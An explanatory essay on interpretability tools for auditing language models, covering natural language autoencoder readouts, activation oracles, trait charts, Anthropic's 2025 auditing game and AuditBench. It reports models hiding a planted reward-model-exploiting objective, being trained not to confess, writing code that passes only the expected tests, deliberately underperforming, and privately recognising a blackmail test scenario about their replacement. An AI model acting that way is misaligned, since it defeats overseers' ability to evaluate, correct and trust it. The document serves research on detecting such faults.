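### A reply in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, a distressed user mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. References to Russian appeared in the readouts before the word "vodka" appeared in the conversation. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In all five such conversations they examined, each with a different language, references to the language of the coming reply appeared in the readouts well before the model used it, and references to other foreign languages hardly ever appeared.

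The model seemed to treat small cues as signs that the user's first language was not English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that it had learned this from faulty training examples, in which the user's message had been translated into English but the response had not. They later found such examples.

This is probably the best evidence that the readouts are useful, because the researchers confirmed the suspicion without relying on the readouts. But the readouts did not point to the training data. People who knew how Anthropic prepares its data had to make that connection themselves, whereas a Whyline user could have followed recorded links from one step to the next.

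### Editing a readout

The reconstructor also lets researchers test a readout by changing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The readout at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, as if the model had chosen the rhyme before starting the second line.

The researchers edited the readout, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

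*v* = *ĥ*(edited text) − *ĥ*(original text)

They steered the model by adding *v* to its activation at the line break. This worked about half the time, and the model ended its line in "mouse" or "house". Some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The activation at the line break evidently influences the rhyme, but the experiment doesn't establish that the rest of the readout was right. Adding *v* might also simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse".

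Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the readouts and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit contained no instruction to do so. This is better evidence that the readout captured something the model used. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

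### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Developers test models in staged situations, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would otherwise. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a plain-language readout of the model's internal state contained the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

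To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and had a language model check the readouts for signs of a test. One sign was enough to flag the transcript. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports the following rates:

| Setting | Transcripts flagged |
|---|---|
| Test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
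| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | Less than 1% |

In the destructive-coding test, the model never mentioned being tested in its own text.

Nobody can observe directly whether the model recognised a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. Steering the model towards an internal direction associated with being tested raised the measured rate on all six tests they tried, and steering it the other way lowered the rate. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same in every case, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

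These checks are good evidence that the readouts respond to some difference between tests and ordinary use, but that difference need not be a belief about being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that an activation representing an artificial prompt, or the typical format of a benchmark, would pass the same checks.

The percentages are also hard to interpret by themselves. If the checker wrongly flagged one readout in 1,000, it would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts, because each transcript has 50 readouts. In the blackmail test, the readouts revealed awareness less often than the model's own written reasoning did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects anything.

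### Activation oracles

Users can't choose what a verbaliser writes about, so a recruiter, for example, can't ask it about career gaps. An activation oracle is a language model that takes an activation and a question, such as "What language is this text in?", and answers in words.

Researchers need labelled examples to train an oracle that answers questions about a model's activations. For example, they might instruct a model to steer a conversation towards quantum mechanics, save an activation from a later message that doesn't mention the instruction, and train the oracle to answer a question about what the assistant will discuss. This works only when researchers already know the correct answers. They could produce thousands of examples of a model following a secret instruction, but they have no labelled examples of models' real reasons for rejecting applicants. A natural language autoencoder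 doesn't need such labels after its warm start.

The question can also suggest an answer. If an investigator asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle may say yes based on the question alone. The readouts about Russian were more convincing because nobody had asked about it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by as much as 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. They used a simple training method and a single narrow dataset, so better oracles are surely possible.

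### How often are the readouts wrong?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues called the rate of false claims "substantial" and found that it stayed roughly the same throughout training. They measured it for claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) quotes an evaluation in which nearly every readout examined contained some claim that the surrounding text contradicted.

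Most of the false claims were close to the truth. For a passage about Korean historical records, a readout named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about a passage's theme were right more often than claims about specific details, such as supposed quotations from it.

The training method probably explains much of this pattern. The verbaliser is penalised little for naming the wrong Korean chronicle, because the reconstructor still produces nearly the right activation, but it would be penalised heavily for describing the passage as a recipe. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing true ones harmed the reconstruction most, and removing false but related ones harmed it more than removing unrelated ones. These differences were too noisy to use for judging whether any particular claim was true.

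Repetition is a more practical guide. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced readouts for the last ten tokens of each passage and found that claims appearing at several tokens were more likely to be true. Suppose eight of the ten readouts for a résumé mention time away from work, and one mentions a year in Lisbon. The verbaliser generates each readout from a different activation, so a random error is unlikely to recur eight times. A recruiter should take the time away from work seriously, but check the résumé for Lisbon before believing it. However, if the verbaliser tends to associate gaps with illness, it may repeat that mistake in all ten readouts.

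Developers can also train the verbaliser to make fewer mistakes. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final training stage that used a language model to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. This made the claims considerably more accurate. When they applied these rewards throughout training, the readouts became vague, presumably because a vague statement is hard to get wrong.

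Neither repetition nor this extra training verifies claims about the model's reasons. A reader who finds that every date in a readout is correct may reasonably trust the rest more, even if nobody has ever checked a claim like "the model sees this applicant as unreliable".

### Identifying a state without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that the loss itself allows a readout to be wrong about the model's reasons. Suppose a readout is "The résumé has a missing year, and the model is treating this as a sign of unreliability." The words about the missing year may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, a false statement about the model's reasons could replace the words about unreliability without raising the loss. The paper calls the part of a readout that picks out the activation "identifying" and the part that describes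 the activation's role "characterizing", and a low loss supports only the identifying part.

Denamganaï proves a related point, that descriptions can be wrong without lowering the reconstruction score. If a verbaliser swapped "reliable" and "unreliable" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before doing anything else, every reconstruction would be exactly as good as before, but a recruiter reading the descriptions would draw the opposite conclusion. The warm start makes such a swap unlikely, but no reconstruction score can rule it out. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which a natural language autoencoder that started from implausible descriptions ended up explaining nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, 0.68 compared with 0.70.

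Denamganaï also tested whether readouts help someone distinguish a true account from a false one. The test used over 90 real chatbot conversations for each of two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote short true accounts of each conversation, along with up to eight false versions of each account that changed one or two claims. Another language model read a readout and tried to pick the true version. Denamganaï measured how much the readout helped:

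gain = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The score is the share of false versions that rank below the true one. Some false versions look wrong even without evidence, so the baseline is the score when the judge gets a readout from a different conversation. With a baseline of 0.56 and a score of 0.615, the gain is about 12% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

That was the result for Qwen, and for Gemma the gain was about 25%. The same judge gained 92–100% when it read the conversation itself. When the task was only to pick the account that belonged to the right conversation, various methods gained 58–74% for Qwen. The readouts were therefore good at showing what a conversation was about but poor at settling its details, which fits Anthropic's advice about themes. An activation oracle, which Denamganaï asked only to describe the text, did no better, gaining 19% for Gemma.

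This test is somewhat unfair to the way Anthropic uses readouts. The judge had a readout from only one token, near the end of the conversation, so it could not look for repeated claims. Both models are also much smaller than Claude. But the details in this test were easy to check, since anyone could have compared them with the conversation.

### Did it change the answer?

For an auditor, the most important claims concern causes. Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, asked two open models for their opinions with and without some pressure, such as a user who stated a preference. A simple classifier then tried to recover three facts from the words of the readouts. Its scores are AUCs, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

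| What the classifier tried to recover | AUC |
|---|---|
| Which answer the model gave | 0.992 |
| Which answer the pressure favoured | 0.814 |
| Whether the pressure changed the answer | 0.601 |

An auditor can see both the answer and the pressure in the text without a readout. The auditor wants to know whether the pressure caused the answer, and the readouts revealed little about that. The classifier did better on a second set of questions, but that set had only 32 distinct claims and was probably easier.

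The activations contained at least some of the information. When the pressure was a statement that most people had chosen a certain option, a probe on the same activations scored 0.859, while the readouts scored 0.577. Denamganaï reports a similar result for hints in multiple-choice questions. A probe could detect from the activations whether a hint had caused the model's answer, but the readouts never mentioned the hint.

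Sood also tested the argument about identifying and characterizing more directly. Sood added a sentence to each readout saying whether the user's opinion had influenced the model, then ran the result through the reconstructor. True sentences improved the reconstruction no more than false ones. This may be partly because the added sentences were unlike the readouts the reconstructor had trained on, but it is also what we would expect if training never rewarded the verbaliser for getting causes right.

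Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B questions with a misleading mark next to a wrong option and tested whether the readouts revealed that the mark had caused the mistake. Performance hardly improved after early training, even when they let the verbaliser read many layers and earlier tokens. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done if its input had been different. The probe results are evidence against this as a general explanation, though it may be true of their task.

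The readouts did better in their other tests. Qwen3-8B was better at identifying an essay writer's native language from readouts of its own activations than from the essay itself, with almost every wording of the question. The same was true of a blogger's age and of the period when a book was written. In an audit, a readout could alert the auditor to look for discrimination if a model that screens résumés encodes an applicant's age or native language but does not include it in its output.

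Longer training did not reliably make the readouts better for such purposes. Scores on every test improved during the first 100 of 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the readouts became worse at revealing when a book was written and which technique the model had used on a maths problem, although the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing think the readouts may lose details useful to an auditor as they gain ones more useful for rebuilding the activation. A developer who stops training when the variance explained is highest could therefore end up with a worse auditing tool than if they had stopped earlier.

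### Why fluent text is hard to doubt

Anthropic's announcement describes natural language autoencoders as a method that "does speak for itself". This is an advantage for non-specialists. A recruiter needs some training to read an attribution graph, but immediately understands an explanation such as "the gap suggests an unreliable applicant".

Plain language also makes the readouts risky. A feature's label comes with passages that a recruiter can compare with it, and a Whyline answer leads to the code behind each step. A readout has nothing comparable, since even the tool's developers can't tell which part of an activation led to which sentence. A readout is also already worded as a conclusion, so readers may not realise they should question it, whereas a score of 0.73 would probably make them ask what it means.

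Readers can't judge a readout's accuracy by how well it is written, because the penalty during training keeps the prose fluent whether or not it is accurate. In Anthropic's tests, the writing got worse as the readouts became more informative. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* compares the problem to an experiment in which researchers asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and then secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants did not notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Their explanations were worded much like explanations of real choices.

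Giving the readouts to another language model doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Sood planted a distinctive word in every readout from runs where pressure had changed the answer, and in no others. A language model comparing the readouts in pairs could have scored 100% by noticing the word, but it scored 43% on one model's readouts and 70.5% on the other's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had better results: their checker for signs of a test agreed with two human readers on 97% of 186 readouts. Because results vary this much, each checker needs its own trial.

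*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* proposes separating claims that pick out an activation from claims about what it does, and marking the latter as hypotheses until someone has tested them. For one résumé, this might look as follows:

| Claim in the readout | How to check it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant was out of work from March 2023 to April 2024 | Read the résumé | True |
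| The applicant spent the year in Lisbon | Read the résumé | False |
| The gap suggests an unreliable applicant | Edit the claim, steer the model with the difference, and see whether the decision changes | Untested |

A recruiter could fill in the first two rows, and after a few dozen résumés would know roughly how often the verbaliser's claims are made up. An engineer would have to run the test in the last row. If editing the claim barely changes the reconstructed activation, the low loss doesn't support the claim.

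A model may also use information that its readouts don't mention, so an omission shouldn't be reassuring. In Denamganaï's test, the readouts did not mention hints that had changed the model's answers. A company could show a regulator thousands of readouts that never mention career gaps, and its model might still reject people for having them.

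## Do these tools help people find faults?

A regulator who receives thousands of readouts may feel better informed but be no more likely to notice that a model penalises career gaps. To find out whether a tool helps, researchers have to give people a system with a known fault and compare how many find it with and without the tool. Ko and Myers did this for the Whyline, and Parnin and Orso did it for Tarantula. Interpretability researchers have done it much less often and have mostly tested other things, such as whether people like a tool or can predict what it will show.

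### A personality chart for chatbots

Websites such as Character.AI let people create a chatbot by writing a system prompt, instructions the model receives before the conversation starts. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested whether a view of the model's activations helps people design such a chatbot. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with about 3 billion weights.

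The researchers first found directions in the activations for eight traits, including empathy, toxicity, sycophancy (being too ready to flatter or agree) and hallucination (making things up). For each trait, Claude wrote five pairs of opposite system prompts, such as one asking for compassion and one asking for detachment, and 40 situations for the model to respond to. The researchers then calculated each direction from the model's responses as a difference between two averages, a common method in steering.

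To score a new system prompt, they took the activations at its last token, *a*, and measured how far they extended along the trait's direction, *b*:

score = (*a* · *b*) / ‖*b*‖

The top of the fraction is the sum of each activation times the matching number in *b*, and the bottom is the length of *b*. If *a* were (3, 1) and *b* were (4, 3), which has a length of 5, the score would be (12 + 3) / 5 = 3. The researchers then divided the score by the highest one they could produce for that trait. If the highest was 6, the user would see 50%. A round chart showed each trait as a wedge, with longer wedges for higher scores.

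Each of the 80 participants designed a chatbot to give emotional support and guessed how strongly it would show each trait. Then 42 saw the chart, and the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to chat and could revise the system prompt as often as they liked.

The chart counted each trait and its opposite separately, for a total of 16, and the researchers could analyse 15. People's guesses differed significantly from the scores on 11 of those 15. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, factual and honest, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated.

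The conclusion that people misjudged these traits holds only if the measured scores are right and the guesses are on the same scale. A participant who gives a chatbot 10 out of 10 for empathy may only mean that it is very kind, not that no other prompt could score higher. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that their method of converting the guesses may have made the guesses look too extreme. People were also fairly good at relative judgements. The correlation between guessed and measured empathy was 0.68, so the chatbots that people expected to be kinder usually scored higher.

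The participants made these guesses before anyone saw the chart, so the errors suggest that people need help but don't show that the chart provides it. Participants who saw the chart wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their prompt, compared with 1.58 for the others. The finished chatbots had similar scores in both groups, and people with the chart felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. They still rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7.

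### Was the extra trust earned?

After the chat, people who had seen the chart trusted their chatbots more, at 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 for those who had not (p = 0.042). Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart increased trust, but the evidence is weak because the people who saw it had already reported slightly more trust beforehand, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

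If the chart did increase trust, the chatbots' behavior doesn't seem to justify the increase, since they scored about the same in both groups. A typical participant would also have seen from the chart that their chatbot was less honest and more sycophantic than they had guessed, which should have made them trust it less.

The chart was also least reliable for hallucination, which matters a great deal when deciding whether to trust a chatbot. To validate the scores, the researchers had Claude write 25 system prompts per trait, requesting the trait at five different strengths, and checked whether the scores rose with the requested strength. The requested strength explained 73–90% of the variation in scores (R²) for five of the eight traits, but only 34% for hallucination. The chart nevertheless displayed hallucination in the same way as the other traits.

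One participant used the chart roughly as an auditor would. They had asked for truth and honesty, saw that these had little weight in the chart, and then caught the chatbot presenting false information. A single anecdote doesn't show that the chart helps people find faults, but a study could count successes of this kind.

### A chart that follows the conversation

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested a chart that updates as people chat. This study had 246 participants, a larger model with 8 billion weights, and six traits. The requested strength now explained at least 90% of the variation in every score. The software recalculated the scores after each user message, just before the model replied, and drew attention to the trait that had changed most.

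Everyone had two ten-minute chats, one with an ordinary assistant and one with a character that would play any role. Nobody saw a chart in the first session. In the second, 81 people still had only definitions, 85 had a chart calculated once from the system prompt, and 80 had the updating version. Afterwards, they rated the chatbot on each trait. The researchers put the ratings on a scale from −1 to 1 and compared them with the chatbot's average scores over the conversation:

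error = √(sum of the six squared differences / 6)

Someone who was wrong by 0.9 on one trait and by 0.3 on the other five would have an error of about 0.46. In the first session, the typical error was 0.6–0.7, and people's ratings after the chat were slightly further from the scores than their guesses before it.

In the second session, people with either chart had smaller errors than people without one. The difference was modest (*d* = 0.36), so a randomly chosen person with a chart would do better than one without it about 60% of the time. People with the updating chart did better than those with the fixed one by a similar margin. People without a chart also became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, though they were no more accurate than before. People with a chart did not become more confident, which is a benefit because an overconfident auditor may stop looking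 too soon.

The main problem is that the researchers measured accuracy against the same scores that the chart displayed. A participant who copied the numbers would do well even if they were unrelated to the chatbot's behaviour. Karny and colleagues reply that people could not just read the answer off the chart, because they had to judge the whole conversation. But someone with the updating chart could come close to the right answer by remembering roughly where each wedge had been.

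One participant, who preferred to judge the replies for themselves, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. Its replies read as supportive, but its empathy score averaged −0.38, so the study counted the participant's rating as a large error. The score may have captured a coldness that doesn't show in the text, or the participant may have been right and the score wrong. Ratings of the same conversations by independent readers would at least have shown whether the scores predict anything people can notice.

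The chart might also miss sycophancy, the behaviour users most need to know about. In simulated conversations with the ordinary assistant, messages designed to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66, but those meant to bring out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the messages didn't make the assistant sycophantic or the score barely detects sycophancy.

### Checking what a chatbot assumes about its user

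Users could check an internal readout more easily if it described something they already knew. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) presents TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows what a chatbot's activations indicate about its user. Next to the conversation, it lists the most likely value for attributes such as gender, with the chatbot's confidence as a percentage. The user can click an arrow to make the chatbot fully confident that they are male, for example, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

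A woman who sees "male, 85%" knows immediately that the readout is wrong, but she can't check a toxicity score this way. She can also change only the gender setting and see whether the chatbot suggests a lower salary. If it does, she may have found a fault without knowing what an activation is, though an engineer would still have to rule out that the lower salary was a side effect of steering. According to Karny and colleagues, people who tried TalkTuner reported greater transparency and a better experience, but this doesn't show whether they found any faults.

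*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 interfaces for working with the internals of neural networks. Only TalkTuner and the two versions of the personality chart are for the general public. The 11 are examples rather than a complete list, but two of the survey's authors also worked on the charts and would probably know of close competitors. The survey also proposes a tool that would let a recruiter compare two matched résumés and see where the model processes them differently.

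The interfaces for specialists have not necessarily been tested thoroughly either. The formal user study of *ConceptViz* (2025), a tool for exploring the features of a sparse autoencoder, had 12 participants. All were computer science students who had already taken part in research on language models, so the study provides little evidence of how well a regulator could use the tool.

### Do trained users read explanations correctly?

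Even trained professionals can misinterpret an explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994. They had deliberately added several common mistakes to the data.

Six participants used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so that a graph can show exactly how age or education affects the prediction. The other five used SHAP, a tool that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Everyone had a printed tutorial. The researchers also asked about the affected inputs by name, so participants didn't have to work out where to look. Even so, most of them missed most of the mistakes:

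| Mistake in the data | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|
| For some high earners, the average age of 38 had replaced the real one | 4 of 11 |
| Three names for the same kind of federal employee | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |

The first mistake caused predicted income to jump at exactly age 38, which should look odd to anyone. The participants did better on more general questions. Ten of them recognised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work well today.

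Everyone in this study used a tool, so it can't show whether the tools helped. But in this study and a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few people could accurately describe what the graphs showed. Participants tended to favour deploying a model even when they had noticed something suspicious about it. They did so even when Kaur and colleagues had manipulated the explanations to make no sense, although more experienced data scientists were less likely to make this mistake.

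That study used much simpler models than today's chatbots, and its tools dealt with inputs rather than activations. Later results are mixed. Huang and colleagues conclude that explanation tools often have a negligible effect on over-reliance or task performance, though designs that force users to stop and think can reduce over-reliance. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which explanations helped people trust language models when trust was warranted, and others in which explanations simply made people trust them more.

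People who debug neural networks for a living may not use such tools much. Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, interviewed four academic researchers with practical experience of the work. Some relied mainly on print statements, structured logs and small tests, as many ordinary programmers do. One preferred to ask ChatGPT for code and refine what it produced. The researchers used software that records training runs and flags problems, but they often had to find the cause themselves.

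They also said that many failures come from the data and not from the network, as with the hospital's misread dates. One researcher's model was especially bad at identifying names that sounded as if they came from a particular ethnic group, so the researcher found more data with such names and retrained the model. Four people are far too few to represent a profession, and Zohra and Johnson chose them partly for their detailed answers to a questionnaire. Still, the example shows that people can sometimes correct a network without explaining what went on inside it.

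### The 2025 auditing game

The exercise Amodei described, in which blue teams searched for a planted flaw, is much closer to a test of fault-finding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused its design, explain how Anthropic planted the flaw. The model first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. It then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. For example, the documents said that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes. More dangerously, it also avoided advising people to see a doctor.

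*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams discovered the hidden objective. This shows that skilled people can find such a flaw, but four teams are too few to separate the value of their tools from their skill or luck. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that success on this task had previously depended on access to the training data. An outside auditor would rarely have that access.

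Just questioning a model can also fail. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a later game in which access to models' inputs and outputs was not enough to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### AuditBench

Games with human investigators are hard to repeat because participants who have learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using a more effective method on half of each group.

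The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target and set its system prompt, and in most runs it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten was right. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each tool, with results including these:

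| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools only change how the investigator questions the target. In text completion, the target continues raw text without the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the target's answer. The helper is another language model that writes many different prompts for the tool and returns all the results. These methods don't read activations, but they need more control over the model than a public chat window usually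 gives.

Tools that read or change activations were less useful. They helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chatting by more than 2.1 points.

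Internals were valuable in some cases, though the averages don't show this. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one version of this test, the investigator found the behaviour in one of 16 runs by chatting, in eight with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. The autoencoder surfaced features related to AI governance, which prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy. But prefilling and text completion with a helper each succeeded in 15 runs, so the investigator didn't need the activations.

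Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that used activations helped. User sampling with a helper worked almost every time on the versions with weaker training, because the target kept writing messages as users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

This is a good reason to question a model thoroughly before looking inside it. The benchmark may even have favoured the interpretability tools, because training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave readable traces in its activations, and real faults may be more diffuse. But Claude Haiku 4.5 was far from the best investigator available at the end of 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect stronger models to make better use of difficult tools. Every target had something to find, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would report a problem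 in a harmless model.

### When the clue is there but the investigator misses it

Some tools produced accurate clues when the researchers tested them separately but did not help the investigator find the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the investigator didn't use the tool. For example, it never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. When the investigator had prefilling, it often made the target begin with words that the target would probably have written anyway.

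Other tools misled the investigator. Steering the targets towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator then spent its time on these false confessions. When it had transcripts from Petri, it asked the target about a third as many questions as usual and missed behaviours that it would normally have found by chatting.

A correct clue did not always lead the investigator to the fault. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not check for that kind of cheating. The students who clicked on the faulty line in Tarantula's output without recognising the mistake had a similar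 difficulty.

A recruiter could easily do the same. If a tool listed "employment dates" among the résumé model's active features, the recruiter might think this reasonable, since a résumé is full of dates. The clue is useful only if someone thinks to remove a career gap from the résumé and run the model again. Developers who test only whether the tool lists the right feature would not notice this problem.

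### Can readouts reveal the cause?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether readouts from natural language autoencoders would help an investigator examine the model from the 2025 game. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no knowledge of the game. To succeed, the investigator had to establish that the model had learned that its habits were documented biases of reward models; noticing the chocolate was not enough.

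Investigators with the readouts could do this without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical success, the investigator asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found readouts that described the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same kind of general text did not reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits.

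This is probably the best evidence that reading a model's internals can add something to questioning it. The readouts helped the investigator connect a habit to its cause, but they did not significantly increase the number of habits it found. For the résumé model, this might mean that readouts could help explain why it penalises career gaps, but that the recruiter would still do better to look for the penalty by editing résumés.

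The conditions also favoured the readouts. The researchers chose a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier work had located the idea of reward-model bias there. Readouts from a later layer referred to particular biases but not to reward models. An auditor who didn't already know the answer might well choose the wrong layer. The researchers also revised the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. That seems fair, because the old rules had undervalued such evidence, but it makes the results harder to compare with earlier ones.

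Finding the right document also helped more than the readouts did. When the investigator could search only the text from the first stage of training, it often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately, which made the readouts nearly a distraction. It did worse when it could search all of the training data, because it expected the fault to come from the later stages and looked mostly there.

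### The missing experiment

The investigators in these last two experiments were language models, and the people who tried the personality charts were not looking for a planted fault. No published study seems to have asked non-specialists to find a hidden flaw in a language model, with and without access to its internals. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny and colleagues proposed a similar study in which users would debug a problematic chatbot personality.

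The closest attempt so far is probably PatchLens, a website where people without a technical background can do activation patching. It shows a grid with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the word closest to the activation there, found with a method called the logit lens. A user can enter an unfinished sentence about which city the Eiffel Tower is in and a matching one about the Colosseum, then drag a cell from the first grid onto the second. If the activation in that cell carries the right information, the second answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

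Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the parts of a transformer. They recruited 61 people with no formal background in AI, each of whom used one of the two tools. On a 13-question test about how language models work, PatchLens users averaged 7.44 correct answers and Transformer Explainer users averaged 8.66, a difference that could be due to chance. PatchLens users rated their own understanding slightly higher, but this difference was also uncertain.

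More encouragingly, people were willing to experiment. Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 people who used Transformer Explainer. Patching was harder. One participant spent a long time on the dragging and didn't think they ever got it to work. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a patch that changes nothing is informative to a researcher, but a beginner can't tell it from a broken tool.

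In an earlier workshop, thirteen philosophy graduate students tried the logit lens in a programming notebook, and nine of the ten who completed the exercise found signs of something potentially interesting. One was looking for gender stereotypes and gave the model pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", followed by "pilot:". The word "steward" ranked highly in the middle layers before the model settled on a different answer. But the student wasn't sure how to draw a firm conclusion about the model's behaviour in general. For auditing, this is an even more important problem, because auditors have to draw such conclusions.

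Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 56 models, so researchers already have most of what they need for the missing experiment. They could give some non-specialists a chat window and others the same window with a readable view of the activations. A third group could get a view with shuffled labels, to check whether any benefit comes from the information or just from having an impressive display. Some of the models should have no planted flaw, so that researchers can also count false accusations.

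The experiment would need to be larger than most of the studies above. If 35% of people found the flaw by chatting, each group would need about 170 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 50%, at the usual 5% significance threshold. Paying participants in three groups of that size would cost about $6,000 at the rate Lincroft and colleagues paid, which was $12 for a one-hour session.

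## What does software debugging rely on that neural networks lack?

The models in AuditBench were known to be faulty because the faults had been planted deliberately, but an auditor of the résumé model must first decide whether penalising a career gap is a fault at all. Programmers rarely have to start there, because they usually know roughly what a program should do. They can also often find the cause of a failure in one place, can check that a repair worked, and can inspect the program they are running. Neural networks fall short on all four counts, but to different degrees.

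### Deciding what counts as a fault

A specification is a statement of what a program should do. People knew the hospital's program shouldn't divide by zero even without a written specification, because almost every program is expected not to crash. The specification for `adder2` fits on one line: return the input plus two.

No such line exists for a hiring recommendation. An employer may have a good reason to want recent experience for a job that depends on this year's tax rules, but is unlikely to have one for a receptionist's job. The career-gap feature could have the same activation in both cases and lower the score by the same amount. Even a perfect debugger for networks would show the auditor only that the gap lowered the score, not whether it should have.

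Developers have published partial substitutes. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules above the instructions of a business using the model, and the business's instructions above the user's. It also gives sample answers to difficult requests. Anthropic's constitution for Claude mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour it asks for and leaves a lot to the model's judgement, apart from a short list of things Claude must never do. An auditor can test a prohibition fairly directly but has to interpret a request to be honest case by case, and two careful readers could disagree about whether a vague answer was tactful or evasive. Developers also write these standards for their own models, and neither document is likely to settle how a recruiter should treat a year spent caring for a parent.

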